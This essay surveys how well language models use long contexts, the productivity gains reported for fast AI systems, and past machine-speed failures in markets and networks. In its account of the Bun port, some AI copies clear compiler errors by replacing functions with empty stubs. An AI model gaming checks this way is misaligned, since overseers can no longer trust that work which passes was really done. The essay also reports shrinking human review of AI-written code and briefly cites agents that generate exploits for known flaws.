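In March 2026, companies were selling several models with a context window of a million tokens, but the models differed greatly in how well they could use it. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. Six months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% in the same range as GPT-5.4 and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000. These are the developer's own figures,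 but Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI might have overcome a persistent problem with long contexts.

A language model that can find a fact in its input may still fail to use it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, with irrelevant text inserted between the information and the question. The researchers separately asked the models to recite the information word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, a small Llama model recited it perfectly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, yet its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

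Even when Du and colleagues used only blank spaces as filler, Claude 3.5's score on the general-knowledge questions fell by as much as 68 percentage points. GPT-4o lost no more than about nine points on any task, and Gemini improved at mathematics. All these models are now old. Moving the information to just before the question didn't prevent the decline, so Du and colleagues conclude that input length alone can hurt performance. They propose having the model recite the relevant passage and then answer from a new, shorter prompt, which improved GPT-4o's score on another test by up to 4%.

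### Combining many facts

A planner usually has to combine information from many places. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability in models with two tasks. In the first, models categorized each message in a long list of short messages and answered questions about the totals, such as whether one category became more common after a certain date. In the second, they answered questions about transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which people play Dungeons & Dragons. An episode's transcript is about 55,000 tokens long, and some questions covered 24 episodes.

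Most models scored below 50% when given 128,000 tokens of text. The individual judgements were easy, and telling the models every message's category raised their scores by only 1 to 11 points. Their main difficulty was keeping track of the results. Some models tried to label every message in writing and ran out of room before they could answer.

GPT-5.2 did very well on the eight-needle test, but it did worse than the older GPT-5 on the message lists at 256,000 tokens. It attempted only 32% of the questions, often describing the rest as impossible, and got about half of those right. Overall, it answered about 17% correctly, compared with 37% for GPT-5. A high score for finding facts, such as Astra's, is therefore not good evidence that a model can combine them. OpenAI's announcement gives no score for Astra on a test of combining facts.

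In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept the text length fixed and made the task harder in other ways. The models searched about 26,000 random words for five in a row in alphabetical order. Some lists also contained eight decoys, each with one pair of words swapped.

| Arrangement of the word list | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
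|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97% | 62% | 43% |
| Eight decoys scattered through the list | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| Eight decoys placed near the answer | 98% | 70% | 64% |

Scattering the decoys severely hurt performance, but placing the same decoys near the answer did no harm, perhaps because the group stood out from the rest of the list. Scattered decoys did much less harm when Jain and Velingker used words from real documents. In that test, Opus 4.6's score fell only from 61% to 49%.

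This apparent memory limit is partly a limit on thinking. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, and they often reached that limit before finding the answer. When Jain and Velingker raised it to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the list without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. But when they fitted 60,000 shorter words into the same number of input tokens, the score fell to 10%. A short computer program could search either list perfectly in less than a second, so a model that could write and run one would have had little trouble.

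### The advertised window and the reliable one

A model's advertised window is the most text it will accept. Its reliable window is the longest text on which it still does a particular task well enough. On a list of about 128,000 tokens, Opus 4.6 reliably found the ordered words without decoys but was almost useless with scattered decoys, so no single number can describe its reliable window.

Developers don't always test a model at the full context length they trained it on. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), for example, went through a training stage with a context length of 256,000 tokens, but its developers tested it only up to 128,000. They warn that the scores don't establish how it performs at the longer length.

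A model's performance can decline well before its context window is full. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying repeated words. Chroma sells technology for searching stored documents, so it benefits when people doubt long context windows, but other researchers have found the same pattern. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All did worse at 128,000, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

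### Notes, searches and running totals

Many systems now store information outside the context window and retrieve what they need. In the simplest method, the model summarises its earlier work whenever the window fills. But OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out details, such as why an attempted repair failed. When Astra works in Codex, the company's programming tool, it can instead keep separate notes and search its earlier windows for anything the notes missed.

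Search works well only if it is clear what to look for. Bertsch and colleagues let GPT-5 search the *Critical Role* transcripts in up to five steps. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read one or two whole episodes. Players return to an event long after it happened, or revise it, so a search can easily find one mention and miss the correction.

Another approach lets the model decide how to read. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a program holds the text, and the model writes code to search it, split it and send the pieces to other copies of itself. The paper reports very good results with more than 10 million tokens, although GPT-5, one of the models it used, has a context window of only 272,000. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) found that with texts under 131,000 tokens, the method often did worse than letting the model read everything, though a modified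 version did better. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the original results, found that models could make many unnecessary calls to themselves, which caused long delays and used huge numbers of tokens. The method may therefore be too slow for systems that have to respond quickly.

If a planner can specify in advance what to count, a system can keep running totals as it reads. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this in a fixed amount of memory and gives only the totals to the language model. It scored 89% over 3,969 tasks, close to its 93% with exact totals. On a smaller set of 174 tasks, models that read all the records themselves scored no higher than 43%.

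These methods close much of the gap for orderly records that a program can divide up. They help less with a tangled conversation, or with a plan when nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, even though this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The combined result is what matters to an institution facing such a system.

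### Memory in a long campaign

A small improvement in an AI system's recall can make a large difference to a long campaign. Suppose a company spends two years campaigning against a new regulation. Its AI system has to remember what the company told each official, what it promised to whom and which arguments failed. If a plan depends on 20 such facts and the system recalls each one correctly 96.3% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 47% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 99.9% per fact, it would get all 20 right 98% of the time.

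Recalling rules and precedents exactly is easier than applying the right one to a new case, since an ordinary database can store every statute and judgment without error. A lawyer with a search engine already has much of the advantage of exact recall. The results of Du and colleagues suggest that a model can quote a rule perfectly and still apply it wrongly.

Copies of a system could also share what they learn. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom imagines a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each has everything the others learned in the past hour. He notes that this requires them all to store information in the same format. Copies of today's models can exchange written notes, but each copy then has to read them. If 1,000 copies each write a 500-token note every hour, each copy has half a million tokens to read. At Astra's standard input price,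 that would cost $5 per copy, or $5,000 an hour in total. It would be better to share only what the other copies need, but that again requires judging what is relevant. Sharing would also spread one copy's mistake to the rest.

No experiment has tested a campaign of this kind. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most long-context tests consist of one question about a fixed document, and that the scores don't directly reflect how a model behaves when it acts and receives new information. *LOCA-bench* (2026) comes closer by testing agents with between 8,000 and 256,000 tokens of context, but even the longest context would hold only a small part of a two-year record.

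### When more records don't help

A larger memory can also hold more outdated information. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models repeated updates to the values of the same items, then asked for the latest values. The old values interfered with recall, and accuracy eventually fell almost to zero. A program could delete each old value before the model saw it, but a company can't always delete outdated information from its files. If a regulator changes its rules in June, the old rules may still apply to a complaint about something that happened in May.

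A larger memory also can't supply facts that nobody recorded. A system could read every Polish government document from the start of the reforms without learning how many factory closures ministers would tolerate, because the ministers may not have known themselves. More material can even make a model more likely to make up an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* tested models with questions about things that didn't appear in the documents. When the text grew from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, the share of made-up answers rose from 42% to 54% for one Llama model and from 3% to 12% for GLM 4.5 Air.

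### An institution's files and staff

Institutions have long used files and staff to make up for the limits of individual memory. The correct answers to the *Critical Role* questions came from CritRoleStats, a group of fans who recorded dice rolls and spells by hand, episode by episode. None of them had to remember a whole campaign, and their records were accurate enough for Bertsch and colleagues to grade the models' answers against them. The fans had much more time than the models, but a regulator can prepare in the same way if it starts keeping good records before it needs them.

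Working in groups also helps people consider more factors. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that shared information forecast more accurately than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 on the Brier scale after the first year. Sotala suspects that the gain would have been larger if the members hadn't each had to read much of the same material and explain their findings in writing. In his 2012 paper, Sotala writes that hiring can increase an organisation's parallel capacity but not its serial speed, and that organisations become less efficient as they grow.

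Staff have one advantage over an AI system that knows an institution only through its files. An experienced official may remember that a strange exception in a rule was added to win one minister's support, even if nobody wrote it down. The institution loses that knowledge when the official retires. An agency's files may contain every fact it needs about a company's campaign, but if one director makes the decision, staff still have to reduce those facts to the few the director can consider at once.

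## Observed gains in organisations that use fast AI systems

When an organisation gives its staff a fast AI system, its directors, reviewers and customers still work at the same speed as before. Most of the evidence on how much sooner such an organisation finishes its work comes from software companies, which adopted AI early and use tools that record when people write, check and release each change.

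### How fast models write

Commercial language models commonly write between 50 and 200 tokens a second, and a few services with specialised chips exceed 1,000. The table compares these speeds with rough averages for adults, counting a token as three-quarters of an English word.

| Activity | Words a minute | Tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing | 40 | 0.9 |
| A person speaking | 150 | 3.3 |
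| A person reading | 240 | 5.3 |
| A model at the slower end | 2,250 | 50 |
| A model at the faster end | 9,000 | 200 |

A model in this range writes 9 to 38 times as fast as a person reads, and 56 to 225 times as fast as a person types. The speed-up on a whole task is usually smaller, because someone still has to use the text. Suppose an official types a 500-word memo in 12.5 minutes and her director reads it in about two. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces the memo in 7 seconds, about 110 times as fast. But the director's reading time doesn't change, so the two steps together take 2.2 minutes instead of 14.6, which is less than seven times as fast. If the director reads memos only on Fridays, the decision comes no sooner.

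The model may also write thousands of words of reasoning before it starts on the memo, or wait for a database search. But few people compose at typing speed. An official who spends a working day on those 500 words averages about one a minute, so the model could reason for ten minutes first and still finish almost 50 times faster.

### The Bun port

One of the largest documented gains comes from Bun, a program that developers use to run JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as it translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days in May. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. On that estimate, the port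 was about 33 times faster in calendar time.

Sumner's figures are self-reported, and he has an interest in the result because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He wrote that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on the new version since June. Willison provided some outside confirmation that the new version works when he checked his own copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun build that had not yet had a normal public release.

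Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on rules for the translation, then tried the rules on three files. Up to 64 copies of the model then worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them. This stage took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and the resulting code did not yet run. The copies spent most of the remaining time fixing some 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests. Even if they had written the first draft instantly, the port would still have taken about nine days.

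Most of the gain came from running many copies in parallel. If all 64 copies ran day and night for 11 days, they worked almost 17,000 hours, nearly three times what three engineers work in a year. One copy working alone at the same rate would have needed almost two years. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, an average of about 11 a second each, which is only about twice as fast as a person reads. They wrote roughly 680 tokens for every line in the final change because they also had to reason, review one another's work and rewrite code that failed.

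Several conditions made this possible. The Bun team already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that worked equally well for testing the old and new versions. The new program was supposed to behave exactly like the old one, so nobody had to decide what it should do. Sumner could also approve the result himself.

He could not have read all of it carefully. At five seconds a line, a million new lines would take one person 35 working weeks. He read some of the code and otherwise checked that the reviewing copies were catching errors. When he saw a bad habit, he changed the instructions. For example, some copies got rid of compiler errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty ones, so he told the reviewers to reject code that needed a long comment to justify it.

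The tests still missed 19 faults, which the team later fixed. In one case, the translated code did necessary work inside a check that Rust leaves out of released programs. As a result, a page-refresh feature worked in the developers' test version but broke in the released one.

The port was also only one step towards a release. Sumner merged the new code on 14 May, and Claude Code began using it on 17 June. On 8 July, almost eight weeks after the merge, other users could still get it only as a preview. The team completed 11 rounds of security review in the meantime.

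### Anthropic's training-code task

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

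The 52-fold figure measures how much faster the training code ran, not how much faster Claude worked. Anthropic warns that the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code left, and warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The more informative comparison, with earlier models and with the researcher, shows a large improvement on a task where a computer can time every attempt and check that the code still gives the right answers.

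Another of Anthropic's examples comes closer to measuring speed. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this work would normally take two to three days. If those are eight-hour days, Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, though that figure comes from a single success that Anthropic chose to publish.

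Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem about whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable performance. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents had ten times as many hours in total, so the comparison can't show whether they reasoned better or only for longer. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

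### From written code to released software

The largest gains come from tasks that one person or a group of agents can finish and check without waiting for anyone else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, examined the later steps in software development. They combined public data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, with records of AI use from Microsoft, GitHub's owner. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier.

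Developers save their work in small bundles of changes called commits. They then use a pull request to propose adding that work to the shared program, and colleagues usually review it before it is added. A release is a version that people can install. The figures below show the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Increase after adopting AI tools |
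|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage. They estimate that AI output and human effort have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. With an elasticity of 0.25 and equal weights for the two inputs (an assumption made here for simplicity), one stage of production works like this:

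output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the output that AI helps produce and H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. If H stays the same, doubling A increases final output by 21%, raising A to 2.8 increases it by 24%, and even an unlimited supply of A would increase it by only 26%. Doubling both A and H doubles final output, so once AI has sped up coding, extra reviewers may be worth more than a faster model.

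Under Amdahl's law, the slow part of a task limits the speed-up of the whole. Suppose coding became 2.8 times faster, the rest of the process took as long as before, and releases came out 1.3 times as often. Coding must then have made up about 36% of the original process, because 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 is about 1 ÷ 1.3. Even instant coding would make releases only 1.56 times as frequent. Both results are arithmetic, not findings by Demirer and colleagues, and they depend on how coding is measured. With the 17.3-fold increase in lines of code, coding's share would be 24%. The calculation also treats all releases as equal, although developers with AI may put more into each one.

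Users seem to be another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Releases of new apps had increased since mid-2025, particularly on Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract customers.

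### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied its records but took no part in the analysis. It did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as close to the best a company could expect.

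Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Some of that rise would probably have happened without AI. After removing changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI at April's level of use. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools. Estimates of the average gain over the whole period range from 14% to 42% depending on the method, and the two lowest were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

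Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising over the following months. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones.

This may help explain why an earlier trial had the opposite result. In early 2025, METR's researchers found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well, although they believed they had been faster. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a commentary last updated in October 2026, notes that METR's later estimates could not reliably establish how large the gain had become. The trial tested tools that are now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it is still a good reason to distrust developers' own impressions of how much time AI saves them.

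At the company described by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the company changed how it reviewed code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
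| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to a decision. The company kept up by letting work bypass the reviewers, and late in the study it began to approve some changes automatically. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many repairs. According to He and colleagues, this is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their data didn't cover service failures or code that will be hard to maintain later.

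Other projects show a weaker version of the same shift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 public code collections from organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the typical review rate for AI-written ones was 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few very active people probably caused it. Among "fleet operators", who run many AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

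AI can also help code reviewers work faster. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 79% used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review. Between 13% and 23% let it write comments without supervision. But 89% also checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which took up some of the time they saved.

### What AI companies report about themselves

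AI companies have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. They also have an interest in impressing investors, and outsiders can't check most of their internal figures. The numbers in this part are all self-reported.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that staff now have far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

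Large productivity gains for individual employees, such as in writing code, haven't sped up research to the same degree. In its July 2026 safety assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. If an hour of agent work were worth an hour of human work, the organisation would have about four times its former labour. But the figure measures how long the agents run, whether or not their work succeeds.

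People also have to step in often. From January to July, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that works at 50 times human speed may still have to wait until its supervisor is available.

OpenAI reports the most experiments per researcher since it began counting in January 2025, but its computing power also grew greatly over that period. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks AI does worst to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

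### Whether organisations set the pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI can spread through the economy only as quickly as people, organisations and institutions can change. This would explain why results lag behind fast tools. Their main historical example is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades.

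A firm can remove the human steps that slow it down, and doing so need not take decades. The company that He and colleagues studied did this with part of its code review, and automated review became more common than human review within months of the order to use AI. At OpenAI, one team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents were answering the questions.

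Whether a firm can safely replace human code review with an automated tool depends on how good the tool is. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is a real improvement. But the estimate doesn't measure how many bugs the engineers catch that the tool would miss.

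Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for steps that somebody else controls. A developer can automate every check before a release but can't make people install the app. Anthropic similarly argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

So their view fits the spread of AI across a whole economy better than its adoption by one determined company. A regulator may expect a company's legal review and board approval to give it several weeks' notice of a new product. If the company automates the review and lets a manager approve routine launches, the regulator could lose most of that notice within a few months, even if the AI system gets no faster.

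## Case reports from financial markets and computer networks

For more than 20 years, stock exchanges and network operators have supervised programs that act in thousandths of a second. Several times, those programs have done serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. They followed fixed rules for trading shares or copying themselves, and none of them planned. Their failures are therefore good evidence of how people cope with machine speed, but not of what a fast system that could plan might achieve.

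### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and securities. The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and offers to buy the E-mini had dropped by more than half since the morning.

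| Time (New York) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, whose programs had bought many of these contracts, begin to sell, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The high-frequency programs trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their combined holdings |
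| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:47 | The Dow Jones index of leading shares reaches its low, about 9% below the previous day's close |
| About 2:51 | The fund company's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. It would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which other traders exchanged 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which they exchanged 40,000. The high-frequency programs were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers and so made the selling program speed up. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the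 same number of contracts using methods that also took account of price and time.

An automatic safeguard at CME, the company that runs the futures exchange, stopped the fall. CME's chairman told the US Senate that the E-mini had dropped 12.75 points, about 1.2%, in roughly half a second (Duffy, 2010). Many investors leave standing orders to sell if a price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME's software pauses trading when it detects that a chain of these orders would carry the price too far. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades took place, according to an account by a financial training institute (IFM, 2011).

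The pause applied only to the E-mini. Many firms had programmed their own systems to stop trading if prices moved suddenly, so that staff could check what was wrong. Each firm's precaution was sensible, but when many firms withdrew at once, some shares had almost no buyers left. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the shares' 2:40 prices, some of them for a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

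The steepest part of the E-mini's fall lasted less than five minutes. The regulators' staff published preliminary findings after 12 days (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*) and their full report after almost five months. The report's explanation was incomplete, and it did not mention Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in London. In 2015, US authorities charged him with contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to this practice, called spoofing, in 2016, but researchers still disagree about how much his orders mattered.

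### Knight Capital's missing off switch

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because its staff couldn't work out what to switch off to stop its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

Knight had installed new code on its order-sending system over the preceding days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, which was supposed to split a customer's order into small ones and stop once it had filled the total. In 2005, Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not retested the rest. The new code reused the old function's activation signal, so when orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server began sending small orders and didn't stop when the totals were filled. It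 produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second.

Senior employees at Knight saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts when the market opened. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the old function, starting an hour and a half before the opening, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff struggled to understand what they saw because the account collected positions from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy. They had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well.

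The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The firm ended up with positions of about $6.65 billion. If those positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit, or even at a hundred times it, would have prevented nearly all of the loss, even if no one understood the fault. Disconnecting the whole system by hand after five minutes would have prevented most of the loss.

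A rule already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a system that was mistakenly using test data cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could fail in a similar way.

### Price changes faster than human reactions

Knight's staff had time to intervene, although they made a mistake. In much shorter events, no one can intervene. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013) examines price changes that were over within a second and a half. An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counts 18,520 of them in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 every trading day.

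Johnson and colleagues counted an event when a share's price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8% in total. They found that the pattern of these events changed abruptly when they lasted less than about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate. They concluded that below these durations the market enters an "all-machine phase" in which programs react only to one another. In their model, sudden jumps become common when there are more programs than distinct strategies, because many programs then make the same trade at once.

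Other researchers doubt that explanation. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the events they examined from 2007 and 2008. A person could have placed that order. If a fund manager sells more shares than buyers want near the current price, the exchange's computers fill the order at lower and lower prices within milliseconds, without any program reacting to another.

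Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found a similar pattern in data from a later period, when programs did nearly all the trading. Among 100 heavily traded American shares, they counted 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events came from American Airlines shares on a single day, during a rush of buying. The gap between the best buying and selling prices typically widened before an event began, a sign that few people or programs were willing to trade. Henrichs and colleagues think traders had probably cancelled many of their offers, leaving gaps between the remaining prices, so the next large order moved the price sharply. They don't rule out other causes, and they lacked the full record of orders needed to settle the question.

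There is good evidence that markets often move too fast for a person to step in, but much weaker evidence that programs reacting to one another cause most of these moves. An event can happen very fast without a fast decision causing it.

### The Slammer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without help from a user. Slammer, which appeared on 25 January 2003, exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed its spread from records of network traffic. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. After roughly three minutes, the worm was sending over 55 million probes a second to find more machines to infect. It infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

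At its initial rate, the worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in about two and a quarter minutes, but its own traffic clogged the networks and slowed it down. Under the rule that a correction must arrive within about 1.44 doubling times, network operators would have had 12 seconds to notice, understand, decide and act. An earlier worm, Code Red, doubled about every 37 minutes in 2001, so operators would have had 53 minutes under the same rule.

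The Slammer worm was a very simple program of 376 bytes. It picked addresses at random and sent a copy of itself to each. It carried no instructions to steal or destroy data, but the traffic it caused disrupted cash machines and airline flights. Operators could stop it by blocking one kind of message that most networks didn't need, because the worm couldn't switch to another way of spreading.

The defenders could have avoided the race. Microsoft had published a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

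### Flaws that attackers use before defenders repair them

Six months now seems a long time between disclosure and attack. VulnCheck (2025), a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, reported that about 32% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2025 were being exploited on or before the day of public disclosure, up from about 24% in 2024. Attackers never use the great majority of published flaws, so the share of all flaws exploited that soon is far smaller.

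Organisations often take weeks to repair security flaws. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that during the year they fully repaired only about 54% of exploited flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as those that let staff log in from home. The median repair took 32 days. A 2021 order from the US cybersecurity agency CISA normally gave federal agencies two weeks to repair a recent flaw once CISA had evidence that attackers were using it. An agency could meet that deadline and still be exposed for two weeks to an attack that began on the day the flaw was disclosed.

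VulnCheck sells information about such threats, and Verizon sells security services, so both benefit when customers worry. Their figures start from different events and cover different flaws, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't give the average time that a company is exposed. Still, both sets of figures indicate that attackers often act before companies do.

Language models may shorten the attackers' preparation further. Ullah and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built a system of AI agents that read public descriptions of flaws and tried to reproduce them. It produced working attacks for 428 of 841 flaws, at an average of $2.77 each. This was a laboratory result on known flaws, and it doesn't show how many real systems an attacker could have entered.

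Writing patches faster would help defenders less than it might seem, because many companies wait to install a patch until they have tested it or can restart a machine without interrupting customers. A company can still respond at once if it has decided in advance which machines to disconnect while it waits for a patch, and who may give the order.

### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker is a rule that people set in advance and a machine carries out. Its designers choose what to measure, the threshold that triggers it, what it stops and how activity resumes. On American stock exchanges, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close now halts trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Like the shop guard's rule about theft, this is a cached response, so nobody has to understand why the market fell before the breaker acts.

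Sandberg sets three conditions for a good trigger.

- **It must be sufficient.** Whenever the reading crosses the line, a halt should really be needed. Otherwise the breaker causes false alarms.
- **It must be necessary.** A halt should never be needed unless the reading crosses the line. Otherwise the breaker misses some emergencies.
- **It must be of high quality.** The reading has to capture the danger itself, not something that usually accompanies it.

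The market-wide breaker in force in May 2010 failed the second condition. It required a 10% fall to halt trading, and after 2:30 p.m. even that would not have been enough. One of Knight's controls had a similar gap. It limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the disaster.

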